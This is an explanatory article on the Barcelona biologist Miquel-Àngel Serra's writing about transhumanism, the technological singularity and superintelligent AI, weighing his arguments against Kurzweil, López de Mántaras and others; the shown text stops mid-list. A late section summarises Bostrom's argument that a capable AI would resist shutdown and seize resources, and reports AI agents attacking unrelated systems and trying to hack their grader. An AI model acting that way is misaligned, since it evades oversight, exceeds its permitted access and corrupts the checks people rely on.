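# Miquel-Àngel Serra's views on the technological singularity and superintelligent AI

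## Miquel-Àngel Serra and the Spanish debate on the singularity

Miquel-Àngel Serra Beltrán (born in Barcelona in 1961) is a biologist and research manager. Since 2013 he has written and spoken about transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits such as ageing and death through technology. He did much of this work with Albert Cortina, a lawyer and urban planner also from Barcelona. Their work covers the technological singularity, a predicted point at which technology, driven by artificial intelligence (AI), changes so fast that people living before it cannot foresee what follows. It also covers superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Serra criticises the transhumanist programme. He welcomes technology that treats illness but opposes using it to turn humans into another kind of being.

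### Career

Serra holds a doctorate in biology from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, with a thesis in biochemistry and molecular biology. The fullest account of his career up to 2015 is the note on him in *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* (Cortina and Serra, 2015), the first book he and Cortina coordinated. From 1988 to 2002 he was a research scientist at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, working on environmental toxicology and human health. He then returned to Spain as dean of health sciences at the Universitat Internacional de Catalunya, where he also taught molecular and cell biology and belonged to the bioethics centre. In 2005 he became research manager of the neuropharmacology laboratory at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, and he taught bioethics and research management alongside that job.

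He later returned to Ispra. Universidad Francisco de Vitoria's *Programa Congreso Razón Abierta*, the programme for a Madrid congress on transhumanism probably held in June 2021, describes him as a project manager for the Commission who still collaborated with the Pompeu Fabra laboratory. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Towards a Technological Platform for NANOPLASTICS Detection*, the project develops ways to detect very small plastic particles in the environment.

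Serra's writing on genes, embryos and drugs that act on the brain is closer to his training than his writing on AI is. When he judges how far machines are from human-level intelligence, as in *Human enhancement and functional diversity* (2022), he cites Ramón López de Mántaras, a pioneer of AI research in Spain.

### From a monastery workshop to two books

Cortina said in an interview with the Barcelona daily La Vanguardia, *Albert Cortina* (2015), that the collaboration began in June 2013 at Poblet, a monastery in Catalonia, where both men attended an international workshop on human enhancement. That September they decided to bring the subject to general readers, and La Vanguardia gave them a double page in its opinion section on 29 September 2013.

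Cortina wrote the longer piece, on the singularity, and set out the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, an engineer at Google and the idea's best-known advocate. Serra wrote the shorter one, on human enhancement, with a warning in its headline that enhancement endangers the survival of the species. Readers commented on the newspaper's website, briefly at first, and over the twelve months that the debate stayed open, 213 people contributed 223 texts.

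Màrius Carol, the newspaper's director, wrote in the preface to the book that most of the participants were recognised voices in their fields. The first nine included two architects, a geographer, a lawyer, an occupational therapist and an interior designer, but none of them gave AI research as a profession. Their comments were mostly about values. Salvador Simó, the occupational therapist, objected that some fifty thousand people die every day amid general indifference, and that preventing those deaths should come before any wish to live for ever. Jaume Busquets, the geographer, saw enhancement as a further step in the long history of tools, except that people now use the tools on their own bodies and brains. Cortina had called love and altruism the key mechanisms of human evolution, and Busquets replied that hatred and selfishness are part of human nature too.

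A group that selected itself in this way cannot show how likely Spanish experts thought a singularity was. Cortina recalled that one of the organisers' main questions was whether people would accept a human species improved by technology. Expert opinion on the likelihood of a singularity was not their main interest.

Fragmenta, a Barcelona publisher, published the book in March 2015. It reprints the two articles and the whole online debate, and ends with a chapter of open questions by its two coordinators. The coordinators gave the royalties to a foundation that supports people with intellectual disabilities, a group whose interests became central to Serra's later writing. Serra presented the book at La Pedrera in Barcelona on 23 March with a speech in Catalan, Serra (2015), *Presentació del llibre ¿Humanos o posthumanos?*.

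Serra and Cortina then directed a summer course at the Universidad Internacional Menéndez Pelayo in Santander, from 2 to 4 September 2015, with one day each on the singularity, human enhancement and "neuroeducation", which applies brain research to teaching. The lectures became a second book, *Humanidad Infinita* (Cortina and Serra, 2016), printed as *Humanidad ∞*. Among its contributors, López de Mántaras doubts that the singularity will come, while Eduardo Fernández, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, is convinced that it will. Serra and Cortina acknowledge this disagreement in their epilogue and call for a public debate regardless of whether the transhumanists' hopes are illusory.

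In Santander, Cortina and Serra divided the work as they had in 2013. Cortina opened the part on the singularity with a lecture he had also published as a paper, Cortina (2015), *Transhumanismo y singularidad tecnológica*, and Serra opened the part on enhancement with a survey of the available technologies. As a result, the long expositions of the singularity in the joint books are mostly by Cortina or the pair's guests. Serra's own remarks on it are short and usually come within an argument about changing the human body.

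Catholic institutions and clergy were involved in the debate from the start. In the 2015 book, the coordinators thank the prior of Poblet, who gave theological guidance at the workshop, as well as the abbot of Montserrat and several other priests. They begin their introduction by claiming that human beings aspire to union with the transcendent, and concede that this may sound provocative in a secular culture. Serra said at the book launch that attempts to improve the human condition should be open "to the Spirit". In 2017 he contributed to an issue on AI and transhumanism of Temes d'Avui, a Catalan theology review published with ecclesiastical licence. People from outside the Church also took part. An employee of an Islamic cultural foundation was among the first commenters, and Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who works on human enhancement, gave the opening lecture at the Madrid congress.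 Serra bases his 2022 article on genetics, disability scholarship and UNESCO declarations, and does not appeal to faith.

### The terms of the debate

In a Catalan article, *El repte de transformar l'ésser humà* (Quadern de les Idees, 2019), Serra traces the word "transhumanism" to Julian Huxley, a biologist and the first director general of UNESCO, who proposed it in 1957 for humanity's power to improve itself through science and technology. In *La singularidad tecnológica y el desafío posthumano*, the philosopher of science Antonio Diéguez traces the more radical modern movement to a 1990 essay by Max More, who defined transhumanism as a family of philosophies that seek to guide us towards a posthuman condition. More wrote that transhumanism shares humanism's respect for reason and science, but also expects technology to radically alter human nature.

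Two later definitions recur in the Spanish texts. The first, from Humanity+, the movement's main international association, is about developing technologies to counter ageing and increase human capacities, and making them widely available. Cortina quoted the second in 2013 and Serra in 2019, both attributing it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the association's founders. It includes a moral duty to improve the species and to remove suffering, disease, ageing and even death. Serra argues mainly against this duty, which goes considerably further than the Humanity+ definition, because a person can want a technology to be available without thinking that anyone is obliged to use it.

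For Humanity+, a posthuman is a possible future being whose basic capacities exceed ours so far that it is "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards". A transhuman is the stage between human and posthuman, and human enhancement is the means of getting there. Serra's definition of enhancement has shifted slightly. *Humanos o posthumanos* (Cortina and Serra, 2016), an article El País ran in January 2016 under the headline "Un futuro posthumano", defines it as boosting healthy people as opposed to curing sick ones. By 2022 Serra defines it by its intended result, which is to give someone a new capability, whether or not they have an illness. The later definition works better for hard cases, such as a bionic limb that gives an amputee more than ordinary strength. That would count as enhancement even though the recipient was not healthy to begin with.

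Transhumanists, in the account that Serra and Cortina give, pursue three aims:

- Superintelligence. Humanity+ lists several routes to it, among them drugs, brain implants, links between brain and computer, and the transfer of a mind to a machine. The term therefore covers enhanced humans as well as artificial systems.
- Superlongevity, which the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey represents in these texts. He treats ageing as a disease that medicine could bring under control. Humanity+ adds that people should ideally be able to choose when to die, or not to die at all.
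- Superwellbeing, an idea of the philosopher David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering and then secure abundance and happiness for everyone. In his solo articles Serra discusses under this heading the freedom of parents to select or modify their embryos, and so arrives at germline editing: changes to the genes of embryos, eggs or sperm that later generations inherit.

The tools are known as NBIC, short for nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The El País article gives everyday examples, such as a chip under the skin that opens doors and reveals where its wearer is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Spanish texts often call "strong AI", is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans do. Serra has also adopted the term "functional diversity", which Javier Romañach and Manuel Lobato proposed in Spain in 2005 to replace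 "disability".

Serra's 2022 article mistakenly credits Kurzweil with introducing the concept of the singularity. In 1965 the mathematician Irving J. Good described the mechanism behind it, an "explosion" of machine intelligence. If people can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine can design a better successor, and the successor can do the same. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humans needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, used the word "singularity" for this prospect in a 1993 essay and wrote that it would mean the end of the human era. Kurzweil later popularized the idea and predicted it would happen in 2045.

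Kurzweil also made the idea more optimistic. Diéguez points out that the word "singularity" now covers two proposals, which can be combined: that people will create an artificial superintelligence that improves itself, and that human intelligence will rise to posthuman levels, largely through integration with machines. Kurzweil looks forward to this merger as the way for humans to avoid being displaced. Serra and Cortina took the concept from him, which is why they treat the singularity and human enhancement as one subject. They give less attention to the possibility that occupied Good and Vinge, that machines could surpass humans without merging with them.

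### Serra's texts and their weight as evidence

Serra's statements on these matters are spread over three languages and nearly a decade. The main ones are these:

| Date | Text | Language | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Article on human enhancement in La Vanguardia, reprinted in Cortina and Serra | Spanish | Serra |
| March 2015 | Introduction and closing questions of the first book, Cortina and Serra | Spanish | Both |
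| March 2015 | Speech at the book launch, Serra | Catalan | Serra |
| January 2016 | Article in El País, Cortina and Serra | Spanish | Both |
| 2016 | Chapter on human enhancement in the second book, Cortina and Serra | Spanish | Serra |
| 2016 | Introduction and epilogue of the same book, Cortina and Serra | Spanish | Both |
| 2017 | Article on scientific limits and bioethics in Temes d'Avui | Catalan | Serra |
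| April 2019 | Article in Quadern de les Idees | Catalan | Serra |
| 2022 | Article in the journal Mètode, Serra | English | Serra |

The texts Serra signed alone are the best evidence of what he thinks. Those he signed with Cortina show a view that both men were willing to defend, though the wording may come from either of them. Some passages can be traced to one man. The El País article's description of the singularity follows Cortina's 2013 piece almost word for word, while the question of whether we should conserve our genetic heritage and remain human comes from Serra's.

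Press reports are weaker evidence. In El Mundo's *La tecnología nos hará inmortales* (2015), the reporter, who had spoken to both Serra and Cortina, attributes to Serra a description of the posthuman as a mixture of the natural and the artificial, so superior that nobody could confuse it with a human being. Cortina had published nearly the same sentences under his own name two years earlier. The report also gives 2024 as Kurzweil's date for the singularity, whereas Serra's own articles of 2019 and 2022 give 2045. A quotation that appears only in a newspaper may be accurate, but it needs support from something Serra wrote.

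A web search found no statement by Serra on the singularity or superintelligence later than the 2022 article, which he submitted in March 2021. His name appears once more after 2022, in connection with a bioethics congress in Cartagena, Colombia, in November 2024. A short biography on the congress site, Universidad Militar Nueva Granada's *Miquel Ángel Serra Beltrán*, lists AI and transhumanism among his subjects, but it may be old because it still gives his former post at Pompeu Fabra. The congress's closing statement, Universidad Militar Nueva Granada's *Declaración Bioética Cartagena de Indias* (2024), calls for AI to serve present and future generations and does not mention him.

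## Whether Serra expects a singularity or superintelligent AI

Serra doubts Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045, but he doesn't call a singularity or a superintelligent machine impossible in any of his texts. As a biologist, he thinks researchers know too little about genes and brains to build superior humans. He adopts López de Mántaras's view that AI lacks common sense. His biological doubts still hold, but general-purpose AI models have made part of his argument about machines outdated.

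### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil begins with the history of computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, which Diéguez puts at eighteen months to two years. With a doubling every two years, a chip holds 32 times as many transistors after ten years and about a thousand times as many after twenty. Kurzweil extends this pattern to information technology in general and calls it the law of accelerating returns. He concedes that each technology runs into limits, but argues that a new one then takes over and keeps the growth going, as transistors did when they replaced vacuum tubes. In his view, people underestimate what is coming because they expect the next decade to bring roughly as much change as the last.

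Kurzweil then argues that machines will match humans. He regards the brain as a system that recognises patterns, and thinks a computer can do the same work in a different material. Monserrat (2015), in *El transhumanismo de Ray Kurzweil*, quotes a passage in which Kurzweil asks readers to imagine a machine that laughs at their jokes, makes them laugh and cry, and convinces them that its fears and longings are sincere. Kurzweil expects such machines in 2029 and thinks they will be common in the 2030s. Monserrat admires Kurzweil but replies that a machine can only simulate a mind and will never be the same kind of thing as one. But a singularity depends on what machines can do, so it could happen even if Monserrat is right.

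Kurzweil expects machines to improve themselves between 2029 and 2045 until they control the resources they need for further growth. He sees the merger of humans with these machines as an extension of people's existing reliance on computers and networks for part of their knowledge. He predicts that by the end of the century, the non-biological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the biological part. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

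Diéguez objects that Moore described a regularity in one industry, with no underlying mechanism that forces it to continue. Every known exponential growth eventually flattens, and Kurzweil simply assumes that this one will flatten only after the singularity. Moore himself said that he did not think a singularity would ever happen. Diéguez also cites a 2016 report in Nature that the chip industry was about to acknowledge the end of Moore's law. That point is weaker now, because AI developers have since relied less on the speed of any single chip and more on using many more chips and better training methods. His more serious objection is that more computing power does not by itself produce intelligence.

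### Serra's statements from 2015 to 2022

In his 2013 article, Serra imagined cyborgs with built-in chips and chemically perfected athletes, but did not discuss how likely they were. In the introduction to their 2015 book, Cortina and Serra raised the possibility that humans, transhumans and posthumans would live side by side in the coming decades. They also expected a technological revolution to change everyday life substantially within a few years.

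In the epilogue to their 2016 book, Cortina and Serra thought that AI might soon pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in a written conversation. They described strong AI as still distant, citing López de Mántaras, but worrying for future generations. They therefore separated passing the test from achieving strong AI, whereas Kurzweil takes a pass as the sign of human-level intelligence.

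Their expectation about the test proved right. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when the model was told to adopt a human persona.

Serra's boldest statement under his own name is in the summary of his March 2017 talk in Barcelona, printed in Fundació Casa de Misericòrdia de Barcelona's *Intel·ligència artificial i transhumanisme* (2017). He wrote that robotics, AI, molecular biology, neuroscience and other emerging technologies would bring about a radically different world, unimaginable now, in only a few decades. This is close to the singularity in its loosest sense, a change that people living before it cannot foresee. But Serra gave no date and did not mention self-improving machines. In the same paragraph, he accused transhumanists of exaggerated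 "techno-optimism".

He was more sceptical in his 2019 article for Quadern de les Idees. He wrote that neuroscience is making extraordinary progress, but that we are still far, "si mai hi arribarem" (if we ever get there), from copying a human brain into another material or from general AI that surpasses us. He suggested that transhumanists set fixed dates such as 2045 out of unlimited faith in technology, an unsatisfied desire for transcendence, or fear of suffering and death. This may well be true of some of them, but their motives don't make the forecast false. Kurzweil gets his date by extending trends, so a rebuttal has to show where those trends will break, as Diéguez tries to do. In the same article Serra also quotes the association Humanity+, which itself calls superintelligence a long-term and uncertain goal, so his view of its likelihood is closer to the association's than Kurzweil's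 is.

In 2022 Serra repeated the sentence about brains and general AI almost word for word in English, but left out "if we ever get there". After quoting Kurzweil at length, he commented that some of Kurzweil's futuristic views "may be unrealistic or exaggerated", without specifying which, but added that emerging technologies were bringing humanity closer to a world almost unthinkable some decades ago. He also listed superintelligence among the long-term concerns about AI, which suggests he thinks it is possible.

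Serra therefore thinks that superintelligence is distant and perhaps unattainable, that nobody can predict when it will arrive, and that technology will transform human life whether or not it does. He has not given a date or probability himself.

### The El Mundo interview

The 2015 article in El Mundo gives a different impression. Its reporter, Alejandro Galisteo, credited Serra with the description of the posthuman and two predictions, all from a piece Cortina had already published. The predictions were that the line between humans and machines will blur and that cybernetic implants will give people new physical and cognitive abilities. Cortina had attributed the predictions to Kurzweil and presented the posthuman as part of the transhumanist view, but Galisteo left out those attributions, so the passage reads like Serra's own forecast. Serra may have recited it to him, or Galisteo may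 have taken it from the book and credited the wrong author. Either way, the passage is not evidence of what Serra expects.

Other remarks in the interview fit Serra's own writing better. Galisteo quotes him on the need to preserve people's capacity to deliberate, a concern Serra raised in his 2013 article. Galisteo also reports that Serra finds it easy to imagine healthy people getting the kinds of implants that now treat patients. This is a modest expectation about human enhancement, and it doesn't show whether he expects superintelligent machines.

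### Which routes his doubts affect

Transhumanists propose several ways of reaching superintelligence, and Serra's doubts do not apply equally to all of them.

| Route | Serra's view of its feasibility | Bearing on superintelligent machines |
|---|---|---|
| Editing genes for intelligence | Researchers do not know which genes to change | None |
| Copying a brain into a machine | Far off, perhaps never | None, unless the machine has to imitate a brain |
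| Merging people with machines | Medical implants already exist, and his objections are mainly ethical | Indirect, since the benefit of merging depends on how capable the machines are |
| Building AGI | Far off, perhaps never | Direct |

Serra argues the genetic point in most detail. In 2019 he wrote that some fifty genes explain 20% of the heritable half of intelligence. In 2022 he gave the same percentages, citing the psychologists Robert Plomin and Sophie von Stumm, but did not give a number of genes. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. If intelligence is 50% heritable and known variants account for 20% of that half, they account for 10% of the total variation in intelligence (0.20 × 0.50).

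This doesn't help much in predicting how intelligent someone will be. IQ scores have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points, and among people with identical scores on the known variants, it would still be about 14 points (15 × √0.90).

Later research has improved prediction somewhat, at least for a related trait. *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay et al., 2022) used data from about three million people to build a genetic score that explains 12–16% of the variation in years of schooling. When the study accounted for parents' genes, the association between the score and schooling shrank by roughly half. Schooling is not intelligence, so the 12–16% figure does not simply replace Serra's 10%. But the drop supports his view that a variant that helps predict an outcome may not be worth editing.

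The 10% measures how well researchers can predict existing differences, but it does not limit what editing could achieve. One standard deviation on such a genetic score corresponds to about 4.7 IQ points (15 × √0.10). If the variants really caused the differences and their effects simply added up, edits that raised an embryo's score by five standard deviations would add about 24 points. Nobody has shown that either condition holds for changes on that scale, and Serra points out that editing can also alter the wrong part of the genome. He is right that nobody now knows how to raise intelligence this way, but his figures do not rule it out in the future.

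They also do not limit a machine built in some other way. In *Intel·ligència artificial*, López de Mántaras (2022) discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself and far surpassed the best human players. Its designers did not need to know which genes make a good Go player, or to copy a player's brain.

### López de Mántaras and the missing common sense

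Serra defers to López de Mántaras on AGI. In his 2022 article, he judges AGI to be far off and cites only López de Mántaras's chapter in the 2016 book as support. López de Mántaras also spoke at the 2017 event in Barcelona, and the proceedings from Fundació Casa de Misericòrdia de Barcelona contain a full version of his argument.

He began with the philosopher John Searle's distinction between weak AI, which performs tasks that require intelligence, and strong AI, which would have a mind. For López de Mántaras, the practical difference is versatility. Every existing system was specific, so a program that played chess very well could do nothing else. The systems also made odd mistakes. One image-recognition system described a boy holding a toothbrush as a boy with a baseball bat, because the internet has far more photographs of boys with bats. Google's translation program could put "the telephone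 is working" into correct Spanish, but when the telephone was "on the desk" it chose the verb for a person doing a job.

López de Mántaras attributed such failures to a lack of common sense, the knowledge people gain from living in the world without anyone teaching it to them. If someone pricks an apple with a needle and says that "it" has a hole, everyone knows that the hole is in the apple. Such knowledge is endless, so programmers cannot type it all in, and a machine would have to acquire it through experience, much as a child does. He thought another obstacle was the lack of a "cognitive architecture", a way to combine perception, reasoning, language and learning into one system. He said that nobody in his field knew how to make progress towards general AI, but he did not deny that it might exist one day. He was much less sure that a machine could ever have mental states.

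In *Towards artificial intelligence* (2018), López de Mántaras again presented common sense as the requirement for general AI. In 2022 he wrote that AI had been stuck on this problem for more than fifty years, with no sign of a solution in the short or medium term. He thinks predictions of a singularity start from the false premise that AI is about to equal human intelligence. As evidence he gave "catastrophic forgetting", in which a system that has learned Go and then learns to tell cats from dogs can no longer play Go. But he allowed that systems able to do several tasks well might appear in the medium term.

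In *¿Es realmente inteligente la IA?*, Lopez de Mantaras (2024) still classed every example of progress as specific AI. By then this was hard to defend, because a single chatbot could translate, write code and answer questions on almost any subject.

Eduardo Fernández took the opposite view in his chapter of the 2016 book. According to Cortina and Serra's summary, he expected "good" and "bad" versions of AI to exist side by side after the singularity, and a struggle between clans. They called him a techno-optimist and found his outlook both worrying and exciting.

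When Serra later wrote alone, he relied on López de Mántaras without explaining why. This is understandable, since López de Mántaras had spent his career building AI systems, but he cannot represent the whole field, where Diéguez describes more mixed opinions. Of 25 leading researchers who wrote about the next 25 years of AI for AI Magazine in 2006, none mentioned a singularity, and most of the few who discussed robots with human-level intelligence thought they were very distant. But Diéguez had the impression that many researchers expected machines comparable to humans before the end of the century.

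### How far his doubts still hold

General-purpose models have weakened the part of López de Mántaras's argument that Serra needs most. In 2022 López de Mántaras predicted that systems able to do several tasks well would arrive in the medium term, and that November OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could do many. Later chatbots can also handle his examples, saying that the hole is in the apple and translating the sentence about the telephone on the desk. But versatility alone is not superintelligence, which by the definition Serra quotes also includes general wisdom and social skills.

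López de Mántaras argued that a system without common sense cannot understand language in depth or handle unforeseen situations well. A correct answer about an apple does not prove that a chatbot has common sense, since its training data may have included similar sentences. But he based his conclusion on machines that could each do only one thing, which are no longer the right ones to judge by. Serra would need a newer argument to show that AGI is far off.

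Parts of López de Mántaras's argument still hold. He thinks the body shapes the mind, so even a very advanced AI will differ from a human. Skill with text does not show how well a machine copes with the physical world, whether it can have mental states, or whether it can keep learning throughout its existence as people do.

Kurzweil's forecast also requires machines that speed up their own improvement, as in Good's "explosion". Serra does not discuss that step in his 2019 and 2022 articles. He doubts whether people can build a machine that surpasses them, but he gives no reason why such a machine, if built, would not go on to build a better one.

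Serra has better grounds for distrusting a fixed date. Machines' success at many tasks does not show that progress will continue until 2045 at the rate Kurzweil's prediction requires. But this uncertainty allows for an earlier date as well as a later one, so it does not particularly support Serra's suggestion that we may never reach the singularity.

None of this concerns gene editing or the copying of brains, so Serra's doubts about those routes stand. But progress on both may depend on AI more than he allowed, because more capable machines could speed up research in genetics and neuroscience.

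## The dangers he sees and the safeguards he asks for

Serra's main fear is that enhanced successors will replace human beings and that the species will disappear. In his 2013 article, reprinted in Cortina and Serra, he wrote that the enhancement transhumanists promote would in the long run do away with what we are now, perhaps after a period of submission to the new posthumans. In his speech at the 2015 book launch, he said that transhumanists want to intervene in human genes expressly to create a new species, and he feared that its members would subject humans to their wishes.

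In these texts the harm comes from enhanced people or from whoever owns the enhancing technology. Serra's 2013 article mentions supercomputers and androids only as things that people with built-in chips could communicate with by thought, and neither the article nor his speech mentions machines with aims of their own. Cortina, however, told Fanjul (2015), a journalist writing for the magazine Buena Vida, that machines might become intelligent and then want to break free of their makers, like a teenager.

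### Replacement and submission

Replacement and submission are different outcomes, and which is more likely depends on how many people get enhancement. If only a minority can afford it, that minority might rule, but billions of unenhanced people would still be alive and having children. If everyone takes it up, humans as we know them might disappear over several generations without being dominated or dying early. Serra places submission first and disappearance later, but he does not explain how the unenhanced majority would die out. In their El País article, he and Cortina also warn that intervening in evolution could end the species, but they do not describe how.

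He gives little reason to expect submission. In 2013 he cited the films Gattaca, The Island and Elysium as pictures of totalitarian societies that enhancement might lead to. He also argued that humans succeeded in evolution because they cooperate. But a better memory or a longer life does not make a person less cooperative, so this argument could equally reassure a transhumanist. History supports his fear better, because groups with superior weapons or wealth have often dominated others while cooperating well among themselves.

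### Enhancement for the rich

In 2013 Serra asked whether it would be fair for a few people, probably the richest, to have all these improvements while most went without. In his speech he cited a report by the charity Oxfam, which projected that the richest 1% of the world's people would own more than the other 99% in 2016. He wanted scientific and technical progress to help reverse such inequalities. Otherwise, he warned, economic oligarchies might oppress the majority in a future "with posthumans or without them", so that part of his warning holds even if enhancement never works. The Oxfam projection suggests that few people could pay for enhancement if it were expensive, but it is not evidence of what enhancement will cost.

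The El País article adds the political danger of an undemocratic "noocracy", in which an elite governs because of its intelligence. Serra and Cortina also feared that people would be turned into sensors or products that serve private interests, the market or war.

Fanjul reports Kurzweil's reply that the internet and mobile phones have spread to the whole planet, including the poorest countries. This is a fair precedent for anything that factories can mass-produce or people can download, but a weaker one for brain surgery or embryo editing, which need clinics and specialists. Someone who got a mobile phone ten years late could catch up, whereas a family with edited genes would pass any advantage on to its children while others waited. Kurzweil's reply also covers who uses technology but not who owns it, and a few companies control the software on billions of people's phones.

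Diéguez shares the concern about access but does not conclude that people should refuse enhancement. In an interview, *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables* (Telos, 2025), he dismisses eternal life as science fiction but considers a longer, improved life already possible. He thinks the challenge is to make it equally available and to regulate it so that it does not violate people's rights. If enhancement could be made equally available, Serra's objection about the rich would no longer apply, and Serra would have to rely on his argument from human dignity.

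### Deliberation and free choice

In 2013 Serra also warned that technological changes to neurons and behaviour might alter how people deliberate and so compromise their freedom. He gave no example, but some drugs for Parkinson's disease provide one. These drugs imitate the brain chemical dopamine and can lead patients to gamble compulsively, and patients do not always recognise the change in themselves. An enhancement that acts on the same brain systems could have similar effects in healthy people.

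In 2015 he told El Mundo about a second way people could lose this ability. If they received all their knowledge from the internet through devices built into their surroundings or bodies, he said, it would be "the end of the culture of effort". He also saw a benefit, since the brain could concentrate on looking for new answers and acquiring new skills, but he said society would have to guarantee that the capacity to deliberate stayed intact. Part of this concern now applies even without implants, because chatbots supply arguments and recommendations as well as facts. People can still reject a chatbot's advice, but it may be much harder to resist a device that changes their own impulses.

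### Friendly AI and Asimov's laws

El Mundo's article also contains the only statement found in which Serra appears to support particular safeguards for AI. Citing him, it reports that a number of famous people back the design of a "friendly AI" that is inherently kind and humane and follows Asimov's three laws of robotics. It is unclear how much of this came from Serra, and neither safeguard appears in his 2019 and 2022 articles. The newspaper quotes him directly only on another subject. He says that we write on computers but should not forget to teach children to write by hand, which fits his concern for human abilities.

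The list of supporters is also doubtful. It names Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Paul Allen, Jeff Hawkins (whom the newspaper calls "Hawkings"), John Holland, Jaron Lanier and Gordon Moore. Hawking and Musk did warn about advanced AI, and both signed the open letter on AI safety that came out of the Puerto Rico meeting discussed below. The other five are better known as sceptics about the singularity. Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued in a 2011 article that it was not near. These five may still have wanted safe machines, but the newspaper gives no evidence that they supported friendly AI or Asimov's laws. Someone may have mistaken a list of people who had commented on the singularity for a list of people worried about it.

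The two safeguards also work differently. The American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term "friendly AI" in about 2001 for a machine whose goals are good for humans and which keeps those goals as it improves itself. Its designers would not have to restrain it, because its goals would not lead it to do harm. Nobody yet has a method that guarantees a machine will be friendly in this sense.

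Asimov's laws, by contrast, are rules of conduct from science fiction. Isaac Asimov first listed them in a 1942 story:

1. A robot must not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law.
3. It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the first two.

Asimov built many of his plots on the ways these laws go wrong. In the 1942 story, a robot on Mercury receives a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. At a certain distance from the pool, the pull of the order exactly balances the robot's drive to protect itself, so it runs in circles.

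Real engineers would also have to define "harm" and "human being" precisely enough for a machine to apply. This would be hard because surgeons cut people to heal them, and Serra and the transhumanists could not agree on whether a posthuman counts as human. The first law also outranks obedience, so a robot that followed it strictly would have to stop people from smoking or climbing mountains, which would override the free decisions that Serra wants to protect.

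A more basic difficulty is that developers cannot insert an unbreakable law into the program of a present-day AI model, because the model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers. Developers can write down principles and train a model to follow them, but this only makes obedience more likely. Even perfect obedience would not remove Serra's fear of oligarchies, since the owners of obedient robots could use them to control other people.

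### Machines with goals of their own

In his 2022 article, Serra divides concerns about AI into short-term and long-term ones, following the research agenda that accompanied the Puerto Rico letter. The short-term concerns are self-driving cars and civilian drones, lethal autonomous weapons, privacy, and the effect on jobs. The long-term concerns include an existential risk to humans from AGI and superintelligence. Serra does not explain how a superintelligence would endanger anyone, and moves on to genome editing, the article's main subject.

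Bostrom, whose definition of transhumanism Serra quotes, supplied the missing explanation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argues that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable machine could pursue almost any goal, even a trivial one such as making paper clips. Whatever the goal, it would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire more resources, because both would help it succeed. It could therefore destroy humanity because humans were in the way, without hating them or wanting to rule them. An AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended is called misaligned.

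If Bostrom is right, Serra's safeguards against elites would not be enough. Wide access to a misaligned machine does not make it safer, and the machine would endanger its owners along with everyone else. Bostrom's argument has gaps too, since a machine might not pursue a single goal so relentlessly, and its makers might notice and correct the problem in time.

Some evidence now comes from real systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. The incident shows that harmful behaviour can arise without an enhanced human or a malicious owner directing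 it, though it does not show that machines will seize power.

Marco Schorlemmer, an AI researcher in Catalonia, objects to this whole way of looking at the problem. His article *La distracció d'una intel·ligència artificial sobrehumana* (Quadern de les Idees, 2019) appeared in the same magazine as Serra's, six weeks later. He argues that AI researchers have replaced intelligence with the narrower ability to choose the action that scores best in a mathematical model. Work on "aligning" machines with human values keeps that model and adds the values to it. Meanwhile, large technology companies collect data on people's behaviour to predict it, and could earn still more by changing it. As an example of the harm such systems can already do, Schorlemmer cites the Chicago police's use of algorithms to identify people likely to be involved in shootings. A later study found no fall in crime, but more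 arrests among certain groups.

Schorlemmer's argument supports Serra's fears about oligarchies and free choice, and shows that a company could influence people's decisions without touching their brains. It is less convincing as a reason to set misalignment aside. Schorlemmer expected the most immediate impact to come from specialised applications, but general-purpose models now do much of what those applications were expected to do. The two dangers can also reinforce each other, since companies competing for profit have less reason to spend time on safety. Amodei himself writes that commercial incentives can lead to a "race to the bottom".

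The events of 2026 make Serra's "long-term" label hard to defend. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warned of a real risk that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI. In September, Amodei called for slower development because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

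### Public debate and two meetings in 2015

Serra asks most consistently for public debate. In the introduction to their 2015 book, Cortina and Serra ask experts and "groups of power" to explain their projects openly to the rest of society. The El País article calls for a debate across disciplines, democratic control, and a global ethics based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Serra had already called for suitable regulation in 2013, and in his speech he hoped for a universal consensus on using new technologies for everyone's benefit. None of these requests is a call to halt technology in general, and Cortina told the magazine Ethic in 2015 that society should not slow down this stage of evolution.

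For examples of prudence, Serra turns in 2022 to two meetings of January 2015. At the first, in Puerto Rico, the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, circulated an open letter to AI researchers. It called for extensive research on how to maximise the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. The second, in Napa, California, dealt with gene editing, which new techniques such as CRISPR had made easier and more precise. Its participants, among them the Nobel laureate David Baltimore, proposed four measures:

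- strongly discouraging any clinical use of germline editing in humans
- setting up forums for discussion
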